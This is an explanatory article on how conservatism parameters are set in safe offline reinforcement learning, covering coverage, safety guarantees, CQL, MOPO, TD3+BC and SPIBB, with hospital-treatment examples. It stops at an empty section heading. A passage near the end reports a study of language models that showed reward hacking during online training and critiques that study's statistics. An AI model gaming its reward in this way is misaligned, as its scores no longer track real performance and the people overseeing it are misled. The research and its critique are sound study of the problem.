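# Hand-Tuned and Data-Driven Conservatism Parameters in Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning

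## Offline reinforcement learning, conservatism and safety guarantees

In offline reinforcement learning, called batch reinforcement learning in older work, an algorithm learns to make a series of decisions from a fixed dataset of past interactions, with no new interaction during training. In the more familiar online form, the algorithm tries actions, observes the results and adjusts, which is often too expensive or dangerous. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) give the example of medicine, where clinicians would hesitate to treat a patient even with a fully trained system and would not use a half-trained one, but hospitals already hold records of how physicians treated earlier patients.

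Most offline algorithms have a conservatism parameter, a number that sets how strongly the algorithm penalises or forbids actions that the dataset covers poorly. It is a hyperparameter, meaning that someone fixes it before training and training does not change it. People usually choose its value by hand or by running trained systems in the real environment, and the proof that an algorithm is safe often does not cover the value they choose.

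### States, actions and values

In a hospital's log of treatment decisions, each row holds a patient's condition at some hour (the state $s$), the treatment a physician gave (the action $a$), a score for how the patient did over the next few hours (the reward $r$), and the condition at the end of them (the next state $s'$). The change from $s$ to $s'$ is a transition, and $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability of reaching $s'$ when a patient in state $s$ receives treatment $a$. Together with a distribution of starting states, these elements form a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model in the field. It assumes that the next state depends on the past only through the present state and action. Patient data fit this assumption imperfectly because symptoms and tests reveal only part of a patient's condition, and Levine and colleagues suggest, for medical use, a version of the model with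 partly hidden states.

A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The behaviour policy, $\pi_b$, is the policy that produced the dataset. Here it is the pooled habits of the hospital's physicians. Researchers call the behaviour policy the baseline policy when a new policy must do at least as well as it does.

The usual measure of a policy is its expected return, the average total reward over an episode such as one hospital stay:

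$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\Big].$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps ahead counts about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return when a patient starts in state $s$ and the hospital follows $\pi$. The action-value function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the hospital gives treatment $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards. Anyone who knew $Q^\pi$ could improve on $\pi$ by picking the action with the highest value in each state.

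Nobody knows $Q^\pi$, so algorithms estimate it through a recursive relation, the Bellman equation:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r + \gamma\, Q^\pi(s',a')\,\big], \qquad a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s').$$

Many algorithms start from a rough guess for $Q$. For each row of the log, they compute the right-hand side with the current guess, then fit a new function to the results by regression and repeat. The log supplies $s$, $a$, $r$ and $s'$, but $a'$ comes from the policy being trained, and the log may not include any patient who received $a'$ in state $s'$.

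### Why rare actions look too good

Learning a policy from logged data requires estimating what would have happened if the physicians had acted differently. A new policy can only outperform them by departing from what they did, and the log contains few or no cases from which to estimate the effect of each departure. Levine and colleagues call the general problem distributional shift, meaning that an algorithm's estimates are fitted to one distribution of states and actions and then used on another.

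The damage comes from combining poor estimates with maximisation. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, explain this using a problem with one state and several actions. To illustrate with numbers, suppose 1,000 patients in the log received treatment A and 70 per cent of them recovered. Ten other treatments appear four times each, and all ten have a true recovery rate of 50 per cent. Each of these has a 5 in 16 chance that at least three of its four patients recover, which would put its rate in the log at 75 per cent or higher. The chance that at least one of the ten looks better than A is about 98 per cent, so an algorithm that picks the treatment with the best average will nearly always pick a worse one.

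The error spreads across decisions because an inflated value for a rare action in state $s'$ enters the regression target for every state that leads to $s'$, and the next round of regression carries it further back. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) named this extrapolation error and judged it implausible that a practical dataset would contain every combination of state and action. Levine and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a standard online algorithm learned a simulated running task from a fixed dataset. The return rose at first and then fell sharply as training continued, while the algorithm's value estimates became increasingly wrong. Larger datasets generally did not prevent the fall, which suggests that the cause was not ordinary overfitting.

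States can shift too, since a hospital's new policy may lead patients through conditions that the log hardly contains. Levine and colleagues illustrate the problem with a result about imitation, in which the training data include the optimal action for every logged state. If the trained policy errs with probability $\epsilon$ on states like those in the data, the best possible bound on its expected number of mistakes over $H$ steps grows as $H^2\epsilon$, because one mistake can lead to unfamiliar states where the rate $\epsilon$ no longer holds and the policy may go on erring until the episode ends. If the learner can also collect correct actions for the states that its own policy visits, the bound grows only as $H\epsilon$. With 20 steps and an error rate of 1 per cent, the two terms are 4 and 0.2.

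New interaction would also correct the estimates for the overrated treatments. If the hospital used one, fewer patients would recover than predicted, and the estimate would come down. Offline learning doesn't allow this experiment, so the usual substitute is conservatism. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes two common forms. Some methods keep the new policy close to the behaviour policy, and others learn a value function that lies below the true one.

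In the example above, a conservative rule would rank treatments by the bottom of a confidence interval instead of by the average. A 95 per cent interval for treatment A runs from about 67 to 73 per cent. For a treatment with four recoveries out of four it runs from about 40 to 100 per cent, so A wins. Jiang and Xie show what this rule costs. Write $R(a)$ for the true average reward of an action, $R^-(a)$ for its lower bound, $a^*$ for the best action and $\hat a$ for the one with the highest lower bound. If all the bounds are valid, then $R(\hat a) \ge R^-(\hat a) \ge R^-(a^*)$, and so

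$$R(a^*) - R(\hat a) \;\le\; R(a^*) - R^-(a^*).$$

The loss is at most the amount by which the rule underestimates the best action, however large its errors on the other actions. It is therefore small if physicians have often used the best treatment, but if they have hardly used it, conservatism may lead the rule to pass it over. Levine and colleagues make the same point about staying close to the behaviour policy, since that policy and every policy near it may be much worse than the best one the data could support. Too high a conservatism parameter makes the rule copy the physicians, while too low a one allows it to choose overrated treatments again.

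### Coverage

How much conservatism a problem needs depends on coverage, which is how well the dataset represents the states and actions that a given policy would visit. A common measure compares two frequencies. Let $d^\pi(s,a)$ be the (discounted) share of time that policy $\pi$ spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $d^D(s,a)$ the share of that pair in the data. Then

$$C_\pi = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{d^D(s,a)}.$$

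The coefficient is 1 when the policy's frequencies match those in the data and infinite when the policy uses a treatment that is absent from the log. Jiang and Xie derive bounds in which the error in a policy's estimated return grows with $\sqrt{C_\pi / n}$, where $n$ is the number of rows. A policy with $C_\pi = 10$ therefore needs ten times as many rows as one with $C_\pi = 1$ for the same bound.

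Without conservatism, the standard guarantees require a small coefficient for every policy that the algorithm might consider. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, calls this all-policy coverage and regards it as hard to satisfy, since in a game such as Go some policy reaches almost every position. Jiang and Xie give a case where it is unachievable, in which each sequence of treatments leads to a different state. Two treatments and 20 decisions then give over a million sequences, so some policy has a coefficient of at least a million whatever the log contains. Conservative algorithms need only single-policy coverage. Their guarantees are relative to any one policy that the data cover well, which need not be the optimal policy.

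An offline learner cannot change the coverage of its data, because the behaviour policy has already determined it. Coverage is also difficult to measure. The frequencies $d^\pi$ depend on the unknown transition probabilities, so one generally cannot calculate $C_\pi$ from the log.

### Two meanings of "safe"

Researchers use the word "safe" for two different properties of a learned policy. Under one of them, a policy is safe if it does at least about as well as the baseline. Let $D$ be the dataset and $\pi_D$ the policy that the algorithm produces from it. The condition is

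$$\Pr_D\big[\, J(\pi_D) \ge J(\pi_b) - \zeta \,\big] \ge 1 - \delta .$$

Here $\zeta$ is the loss the user will tolerate and $\delta$ is the probability of failure the user will accept. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) treats $\zeta$ and $1-\delta$ as hyperparameters. If the reward is 1 for a patient who survives and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, then $J$ is the survival rate. With $\zeta = 0.02$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the condition allows at most a 5 per cent chance that the new policy's survival rate is more than two percentage points below the physicians'.

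That chance is over the draw of the data. If the same physicians treated a fresh set of patients many times, and the algorithm trained a policy on each new log, at least 95 per cent of the policies would meet the condition. The other 5 per cent limits how often the whole procedure, from recording the log to training the policy, produces a policy that fails the condition. It is not the probability that the policy from the one log at hand is bad. Nor is it a patient's risk of harm, since $J$ averages over patients, and some of them may do worse under a policy that is better on average.

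A guarantee at level $\delta$ is a statement of this kind that fails with probability at most $\delta$ over the draw of the data. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) describes a common way to obtain one. The algorithm uses the log to construct a set of plausible MDPs that contains the true one with probability at least $1-\delta$, then looks for a policy that falls no more than $\zeta$ below the baseline in any of them. If the true MDP is in the set, this bound also holds in the real hospital. Doing this for every state and action requires a large dataset with good coverage, as *More for Less* (2023) points out. The method in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) therefore keeps the physicians' choice probabilities wherever the number of cases in the log is below a threshold, which someone has to choose.

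Other guarantees state that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the learned policy's return is within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum. Steier (2025) surveys these results in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* and warns that poor coverage can make them vacuous, however simple the problem is otherwise. A vacuous bound is true but excludes no possible outcome. For example, if survival rates lie between 0 and 1 and the proof gives $\zeta = 1$, the baseline condition holds for every policy, including one under which all patients die.

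The other meaning of "safe" concerns harm that the designer counts separately from reward. Let $c(s,a)$ be a cost, for example 1 whenever a dose exceeds a recommended limit and 0 otherwise. The expected total cost of a policy over an episode of $H$ steps is

$$J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} c(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

and the policy is safe if this stays within a cost budget $\kappa$, the largest expected total cost that the user allows. A guarantee at level $\delta$ then takes the form

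$$\Pr_D\big[\, J_c(\pi_D) \le \kappa \,\big] \ge 1-\delta .$$

The outer probability is again over the draw of the dataset. The expectation inside $J_c$ is over patients, the course of their illness and any random choices the policy makes. A budget of 0.1 therefore permits an average of one excessive dose per ten hospital stays, but does not limit the number in any single stay. Without the outer probability, $J_c(\pi) \le \kappa$ is only a requirement, and meeting it on estimated costs does not guarantee meeting it on real ones.

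A policy can be safe in one sense and unsafe in the other. It might raise survival above the physicians' rate by giving more excessive doses than the budget allows, or keep within the budget by withholding treatment and let survival fall. An exact copy of the physicians' policy always satisfies the baseline condition, so a strong enough pull towards their behaviour is a fallback for that condition, but not for a budget that the physicians themselves exceed. Maximisation also distorts estimates of harm much as it distorts estimates of reward, because a search for high reward within a budget favours rare actions that happened to show little harm in the log.

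### The problem of choosing a setting

In supervised learning, where the task is to predict known labels, a developer can easily check a setting by training a model, applying it to examples kept out of training and counting the errors. Jiang and Xie give the standard bound. For a fixed model and $n$ independent held-out examples, the measured error rate differs from the true one by at most $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. With 10,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is about 1.4 percentage points, however complicated the model is.

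An offline learner has no such check. Held-out rows of the hospital's log show what happened after the physicians' choices, but not what would have happened where a new policy would have chosen differently. The developer can train one policy for each value of the conservatism parameter, but cannot observe which of them would have treated patients best or which would have exceeded the cost budget. Off-policy evaluation tries to estimate this from the log, but it is limited by the same thin coverage that made conservatism necessary, and its estimators have hyperparameters of their own. Testing the candidates on patients would answer the question, but offline learning is supposed to avoid that interaction. Using the value in a safety proof may give a policy that hardly departs from the baseline, or a vacuous bound. If the developer uses the log to pick the most promising of twenty settings,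 a guarantee at level $\delta$ for each setting separately does not automatically hold for the selected one, because the comparison favours settings whose estimates happened to be too high.

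## What the conservatism parameter does in each kind of algorithm

Offline algorithms apply conservatism in different places. Some subtract a penalty from rewards or estimated values, others keep the policy close to the logged choices, and constrained methods penalize harm. The parameters that control the strength of conservatism have different units, and in one popular method a larger value means less conservatism.

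### A choice between two actions

Suppose a hospital scores each patient's outcome between 0 and 1. Its log contains 100 patients who received action A, with a mean score of 0.50, and four who received action B, with a mean of 0.70. A rule that picks the higher average chooses B. A conservative rule subtracts a penalty that shrinks as the number of samples $n(a)$ grows:

$$\text{score}(a) = \bar r(a) - \frac{k}{\sqrt{n(a)}} .$$

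The conservatism parameter is $k$. The penalty is $k/10$ for A and $k/2$ for B, so the scores are $0.50 - 0.1k$ and $0.70 - 0.5k$. Both scores are 0.45 at $k = 0.5$. The rule selects B when $k$ is below 0.5 and A when it is above.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent values in a fixed range, connects $k$ to a probability of error. For rewards between 0 and 1, a sample mean exceeds the true mean by $k/\sqrt n$ or more with probability at most $e^{-2k^2}$, whatever $n$ is. Suppose the hospital accepts a 10 per cent chance that at least one score exceeds its action's true mean ($\delta = 0.1$), and splits this equally between the two actions. Then $e^{-2k^2} = 0.05$, which gives $k = \sqrt{\ln(20)/2} \approx 1.22$. The scores become 0.38 for A and 0.09 for B, so A has the higher score. At $k = 0.5$, the bound on the probability of error is $e^{-0.5}$, or about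 61 per cent, for each action and 121 per cent for the two together, which guarantees nothing.

The 61 per cent is an upper bound, and the real failure rate may be much lower. If each patient's score were 0 or 1 with equal probability, the mean of four scores would exceed the true mean by at least the penalty at $k = 0.5$ about 31 per cent of the time, and the mean of 100 scores would do so about 18 per cent of the time. A setting can therefore work better than its proof guarantees, but the hospital cannot rely on this without knowing how the scores vary.

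The calculation also doesn't show which action is better. Suppose A's true mean is 0.50. If B's is 0.70, setting $k$ at 1.22 selects A and lowers the expected outcome by 0.20 per patient. If B's is 0.30, setting $k$ at 0.4 selects B and lowers it by the same amount. Data from four patients are too few to tell which case is true.

### Penalties on uncertain values and rewards

Pessimistic value iteration applies the same rule to a series of decisions. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, work backwards from the last step of an episode. At step $h$ the algorithm estimates the reward plus the value of the next state, then subtracts a penalty $\Gamma_h$:

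$$\hat Q_h(s,a) = \hat r_h(s,a) + \hat{\mathbb{E}}\big[\hat V_{h+1}(s') \mid s,a\big] - \Gamma_h(s,a).$$

The policy takes the action with the highest $\hat Q_h$, and the algorithm uses that reduced value to calculate values for the previous step. Uncertainty about a late treatment therefore lowers the estimated value of the earlier treatments that lead to it. Online algorithms often add a similar term as a bonus to encourage exploration of rare actions, but Jin, Yang and Wang reverse its sign.

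Their proof requires the penalty to be at least as large as the estimation error. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data Sharing*, the full condition is that, with probability at least $1-\xi$, the estimate of reward plus next value differs from the true one by no more than the penalty $\Gamma_h(s,a)$ at every state, action and step at once.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data Sharing through Kernel Function Approximation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls a penalty that meets this condition a $\xi$-uncertainty quantifier. Because the condition limits errors in both directions, $k$ in the two-action example would have to be 1.36 instead of 1.22 under Hoeffding's inequality.

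The analysis by Jin and colleagues shows what goes wrong on either side of the right size. Let $\iota_h(s,a)$ be the amount by which $\hat Q_h$ falls short of the true reward plus the true average of $\hat V_{h+1}$. If $\hat\pi$ is the learned policy and $\pi^*$ the optimal one, then

$$V^{\pi^*} - V^{\hat\pi} \;\le\; -\sum_h \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\iota_h] \;+\; \sum_h \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\iota_h].$$

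If the penalty is too small, $\iota_h$ is negative wherever a few lucky cases have inflated an estimate. The learned policy favors those actions, so the first sum adds to the loss. Jin and colleagues call this spurious correlation. A valid penalty keeps $\iota_h$ between 0 and $2\Gamma_h$, so the first sum can't add to the loss, and the second is at most twice the total penalty along the optimal policy's path. Raising the penalty beyond what validity requires increases that total, and the algorithm may then pass over good actions that the log covers only moderately well.

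How large a valid penalty must be depends on the inequality used to derive it. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) describes a Hoeffding-style penalty as overly pessimistic. That penalty is of order $H/\sqrt{n}$, where $H$ is the number of steps. A Bernstein-style penalty replaces $H$ with the standard deviation of the sum of the reward and the next state's value. If an episode has 20 steps with rewards up to 1, and that standard deviation is 2, the main term of the Bernstein-style penalty is about a tenth as large.

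MOPO, short for model-based offline policy optimization, puts the penalty on the reward. The algorithm trains neural networks on the log to predict the next state and the reward, and then trains a policy on episodes that the networks simulate. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, reduce each simulated reward by an estimate $u$ of the networks' error:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a).$$

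In a common version, each network predicts a mean and a standard deviation for the next state, and $u$ is the largest standard deviation among the networks. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) writes the resulting action value as the expected total reward minus $\lambda$ times the expected total uncertainty. An action therefore has a lower value if it leads to uncertain states later, as in pessimistic value iteration.

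In the theory, $\lambda$ converts errors about the next state into lost reward. If rewards never exceed $r_{\max}$ in size, no state can be worth more than $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so a wrong prediction of the next state can misstate its value by at most that amount times the distance between the predicted and true distributions. Yu and colleagues add up these errors over an episode and show that a policy's penalised return in the simulation is never higher than its true return if $u$ is never smaller than the distance and $\lambda = \gamma r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Nobody can calculate the distance from a log, so the working algorithm uses the networks' own estimate of their uncertainty, and $\lambda$ must also correct for the scale of that estimate. If $u$ is typically a tenth of the true error, $\lambda$ must be ten times larger for the same protection.

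A test with data from ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, shows both kinds of failure. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) trained policies at several values of $\lambda$ on data from an expert walking policy. At 0.5 and below, the policies earned high simulated rewards by exploiting the model's errors. At 2.0 and above, they stayed in regions where the model's uncertainty was low and became overly conservative. At 1.0, the simulated reward rose steadily while uncertainty remained under control. These values do not apply to other robots or algorithms, because $\lambda$ depends on the units of both the reward and $u$.

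A large $\lambda$ also does not guarantee that a policy stays near the data. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compared several penalties with two measures, the model's actual prediction error and the distance to the nearest logged example. The penalties identified prediction errors well but distance from the data less accurately, partly because a model can remain accurate some way outside its log. Such penalties are useful for improving on the behaviour policy, but a hospital that wants its new policy to resemble current practice needs a different kind of method. The penalty does not reliably preserve good behaviour already in the log either. According to *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments*, MOPO with accurate uncertainty estimates and a well-chosen $\lambda$ should only improve on the behaviour policy, yet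 in practice it often fails to match an expert whose decisions are in the dataset.

### Lowered action values

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, needs no model of the environment. It adds a term to the regression that fits the action values:

$$\min_Q\;\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_b}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big].$$

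Here $y$ is the regression target from the Bellman equation. The logarithm acts as a soft maximum over all actions, so minimising it lowers the estimated values of the actions that currently look best. The term after it raises the estimated values of the actions that the physicians took. The parameter $\alpha$ sets the strength of both effects.

For a single state, setting the derivative to zero gives

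$$Q(s,a) = \bar y(s,a) - \alpha\left(\frac{\mu(a\mid s)}{\pi_b(a\mid s)} - 1\right), \qquad \mu(a\mid s) \propto e^{Q(s,a)},$$

where $\bar y$ is the average target in the log. In the two-action example, the behaviour policy chose A for 100 of 104 patients and B for 4 of 104. When the two values are equal, $\mu$ is one half for each action. The formula then gives $0.50 + 0.48\alpha$ for A and $0.70 - 12\alpha$ for B, and the choice changes from B to A at $\alpha \approx 0.016$.

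At $\alpha = 0$ the method is ordinary Q-learning, which inflates the values of rare actions. At very large $\alpha$ the added term dominates, and that term is smallest when $\mu$ equals $\pi_b$. The action with the highest value is then the one the physicians chose most often, regardless of how their patients did.

### Closeness to the behaviour policy

Other algorithms leave the values alone and penalise a policy for departing from the log. A common measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. If the algorithm maximises expected value minus $\beta$ times this divergence, the best policy is

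$$\pi(a\mid s) \propto \pi_b(a\mid s)\, e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}.$$

The behaviour policy's odds of choosing B were 4 to 100. The new policy multiplies those odds by $e^{0.2/\beta}$, so it gives B to about 10 per cent of patients at $\beta = 0.2$, to half of them at $\beta \approx 0.062$, and to nearly all of them at $\beta = 0.02$. When $\beta$ is very large, the new policy gives B nearly as often as the physicians did.

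TD3+BC, by Fujimoto and Gu (2021), applies the idea to actions that vary continuously, such as doses. It combines TD3, an online algorithm, with behaviour cloning, which means imitating the logged actions:

$$\max_\pi\;\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\Big[\frac{\alpha}{\bar q}\,Q(s,\pi(s)) - (\pi(s)-a)^2\Big].$$

The divisor $\bar q$ is the average size of the action values, which keeps the balance between value and penalty the same when the units of reward change. In this formula $\alpha$ multiplies the value instead of the penalty, so a larger $\alpha$ means less conservatism, the reverse of CQL. If the estimated value rises with the dose at a constant slope $g$, and the logged doses for a state average $\bar a$, the policy's dose is $\bar a + \alpha g/(2\bar q)$. Doubling $\alpha$ doubles the departure from the average logged dose. With a large $\alpha$, the policy relies on the value estimates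 to choose doses that nobody has tried.

A small $\alpha$ can lead to actions outside the data too. If half the physicians gave a low dose and half gave a high one, pure imitation under this formula gives a dose in between, which may be one that no patient ever received.

### Count thresholds

Some algorithms use a threshold instead of a gradual penalty. The baseline-bootstrapping method, for example, copies the physicians wherever there are too few cases. In the two-action example, a threshold of 4 or less allows the policy to give everyone B. With a threshold of 5 or more, the policy gives B to 4 in 104 patients and A to the rest, just as the physicians did. MOReL, a model-based algorithm that appeared at about the same time as MOPO, ends a simulated episode when the model's uncertainty passes a threshold. Yu and colleagues see an advantage in MOPO's softer penalty, because it allows a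 policy to take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states.

The methods respond differently to more data. Suppose the log grows tenfold, to 1,000 patients on A and 40 on B, and the means stay the same. The table gives the parameter value at which each method stops favouring B.

| Method | Parameter | 100 and 4 patients | 1,000 and 40 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean minus penalty | $k$ | 0.50 | 1.58 |
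| CQL | $\alpha$ | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| KL penalty | $\beta$ | 0.062 | 0.062 |
| Count threshold | number of cases | 5 | 41 |

A hospital that keeps $k$ at 1.22 switches to B on the larger log, where B scores 0.51 and A scores 0.46, because 40 good outcomes are much stronger evidence than four. CQL and the KL penalty use the proportions in the log and ignore the counts, so a setting that rejects B after four patients still rejects it after 40. Unless someone lowers $\alpha$ or $\beta$ as the log grows, the method stays as cautious as it was with little data.

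### A weight on cost

Many constrained methods combine total reward and total cost in one objective,

$$\max_\pi\;\; J(\pi) - w\,J_c(\pi),$$

where the weight $w$ is the price of one unit of cost. Suppose that three policies have survival rates of 80, 84 and 86 per cent, with 0.05, 0.10 and 0.30 excessive doses per hospital stay, and that the cost budget is 0.10. If $w$ is below 0.1, the method picks the policy with 86 per cent survival, which exceeds the budget. Between 0.1 and 0.8 it picks the one with 84 per cent, the best within the budget. Above 0.8 it settles for 80 per cent survival and leaves half the budget unused.

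Many algorithms search for a suitable $w$ during training, raising it while the estimated cost exceeds the budget. The search is only as reliable as the cost estimate. If the true cost of the middle policy is 0.15, the search can't detect the violation at any $w$ between 0.1 and 0.8. An offline method therefore also needs a margin for error in the cost estimate, such as using an upper confidence bound instead of the estimate itself, and the size of that margin is another conservatism parameter.

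### Preferences and statistical error

The failure probability $\delta$, the tolerated loss $\zeta$ and the cost budget are value judgments that depend on how bad a failure would be and who would bear it. An algorithm can't learn them from a log of treatments, so a person should set them and be able to defend the choices.

The parameters $k$, $\lambda$, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and the count threshold mostly represent the unknown error in an estimate. With a complete and unlimited log, there would be no such error and the right penalty would be zero, but the budget of 0.10 excessive doses would still apply. Data might therefore help determine these statistical parameters, at least in principle, once someone has fixed the preferences.

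The two-action example shows how one kind can follow from the other. When the hospital splits $\delta$ between the two actions, Hoeffding's inequality gives

$$k = \sqrt{\tfrac12 \ln(2/\delta)} .$$

A $\delta$ of 0.1 gives $k = 1.22$, and a $\delta$ of 0.01 gives $k = 1.63$. Someone who sets $k = 0.5$ directly has not derived it from a $\delta$, and no $\delta$ below 1 gives that value. A doctor asked to choose $k$, or $\alpha$ in CQL, has to make a technical judgement about error in units that have no medical meaning.

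The division is not exact. If the hospital has stated no budget, $w$ is itself a preference about how much survival to give up to avoid an excessive dose. Once there is a budget, the algorithm should solve for $w$. Someone must also choose how to treat the uncertainty that remains after all the data have been used. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, contrast conservative methods, which prepare for the worst or nearly the worst environment consistent with the data, with Bayesian ones, which aim for the best average over the plausible environments. The data can narrow the set of plausible environments, but whether to plan for the worst of them is partly a question of values.

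### When more conservatism does harm

Ni and colleagues show how planning for the worst can lose reward, using a problem with two actions and rewards of 0 or 1. The log contains only the first action, which succeeds half the time. They trained several reward models on this log, and the models' predictions varied about ten times as much for the unseen action as for the familiar one. With a large enough $\lambda$, the policy always takes the familiar action, even if the other would succeed every time. Their Bayesian policy, which has no such penalty, briefly tries the unseen action once deployed and then keeps whichever action does better. It gains much more when the unseen action is better than it loses when that action is worse. The comparison favours the Bayesian policy where a short trial does little harm, but in a hospital each trial would mean giving a patient a treatment that doesn't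 appear in the data.

The right amount of conservatism can also depend on what a policy has to do later. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained sets of policies on logs from two simulated tasks, running and hopping, with two logs of different quality for each task. Before seeing the later task, the researchers chose an optimistic policy, with a high predicted return, and a pessimistic one, with low model uncertainty, from each set. They then trained both policies for another 100,000 steps with real feedback. Some runs continued on the original task. In others, the researchers raised gravity from 9.8 to 11.5, increased friction by a fifth, added noise and changed the reward.

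On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 an expert, the pessimistic policies averaged 86.2 on the original tasks and the optimistic ones 57.2. On the changed tasks, the pessimistic policies averaged 33.8 and the optimistic ones 68.2. The order reversed with all four logs, although with one of them the optimistic policy led by only 1.5 points on the changed task (54.5 to 53.0), and the comparison includes no measure of variation between runs. It also covers only the two extremes. The policies were tested after further training, so the results do not show how they would have performed if deployed straight from the log.

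Even so, a log recorded under normal gravity contains no information about whether gravity will change, so no method of analysing it could have identified the better policy for both cases. One response is to keep several policies and choose between them later. The paper's own method, HiP3, does this by treating predicted return and uncertainty as separate objectives. On four changed tasks it averaged 82.1, against 62.6 for a pool of five policies that each used a fixed weighting of the two. The paper attributes part of the difference to a known limit of fixed weights, which can miss some of the best available compromises between return and uncertainty whatever their values.

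A study of language models makes a stronger claim, that conservatism in offline training can cause harm in later online training. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, trained Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters, by direct preference optimisation (DPO). This method uses pairs of answers to the same prompt $x$, in which people or another model preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, and minimises the average of

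$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this training. The parameter $\beta$ has the same role as in the KL penalty above, and a larger value keeps the new model closer to the old one.

Sahoo and colleagues trained three models with $\beta$ values of 0.310, 1.000 and 2.379. They then trained each model further to maximise the average score from three smaller reward models, while checking its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Reward hacking occurs when the score rises without a matching improvement in real performance. They measured it by adding up the periods when the score was ahead of accuracy, each taken relative to its starting value. The totals were 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8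 respectively, so the most conservative model had by far the most reward hacking.

The paper reports a rank correlation of 1.0 and describes it as significant at the 5 per cent level. But a rank correlation over three points cannot reach that level, because three values have only six possible orders and chance alone would put them in increasing order one time in six, or about 17 per cent of the time. The paper also gives no standard errors, so it is unclear whether repeating the three runs would give the same order.

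The experiment also did not isolate offline conservatism, because the online stage had its own penalty for departing from the starting model, which also grew stronger as $\beta$ increased. The paper's explanation is that a high $\beta$ leaves the model with less varied answers. Its measurements give this little support, since the three models had almost the same entropy (a measure of variety) after offline training, at 0.81 to 0.82. The mathematical argument for the explanation is also inconsistent, because the paper states that entropy falls or stays level as $\beta$ rises, while its proof derives the opposite.

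The study gives a reason to retest conservative models after online training, but it does not establish that conservatism caused the reward hacking. The simulated robot experiments are better evidence against always choosing the most conservative setting, although that setting did best in them when the task stayed the same.

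## The value a proof requires and the value people use

Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), the method mentioned above, copies the physicians' choices wherever the log has too few cases. Its main conservatism parameter is a count threshold, $N_\wedge$, which a theorem links to a guarantee. Researchers have mostly used thresholds between 3 and 100, but a useful guarantee requires a threshold in the millions for a problem with only 100 states.

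### How SPIBB changes a policy

SPIBB needs a log and the baseline policy that produced it. It counts how often each action appears in each state and marks state-action pairs with fewer than $N_\wedge$ cases as uncertain. It also builds an estimated MDP from the frequencies in the log. If 30 of the 100 patients who received a treatment in some state moved to a particular next state, the estimated probability of that transition is 0.3.

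SPIBB then improves the policy inside the estimated MDP. It calculates the current policy's action values and uses them to update the policy in each state. Every uncertain action keeps its baseline probability, and all the remaining probability goes to the other action with the highest value. It repeats both steps until the policy stops changing.

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* gives an example of one update with four actions, shown here as treatments.

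| Treatment | Estimated value | Enough cases? | Baseline | SPIBB | Relaxed variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | Yes | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | Yes | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 4 | No | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

An algorithm without conservatism would give everyone treatment 4. SPIBB leaves treatment 4 at 20 per cent because its high estimated value is based on too few cases, and moves patients from treatment 2 to treatment 3. The average estimated value rises from 2.6 to 3.0.

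The relaxed variant can lower the probability of an uncertain action but not raise it, so it also drops treatment 1 and reaches 3.2. The safety proof doesn't cover this variant, but the variant did better than the proved version in most of the paper's experiments. A reasonably good baseline tends to avoid bad actions, so the actions it rarely takes are often worth dropping. When the researchers collected the log with a random policy instead, the proved version did slightly better.

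### What the theorem requires

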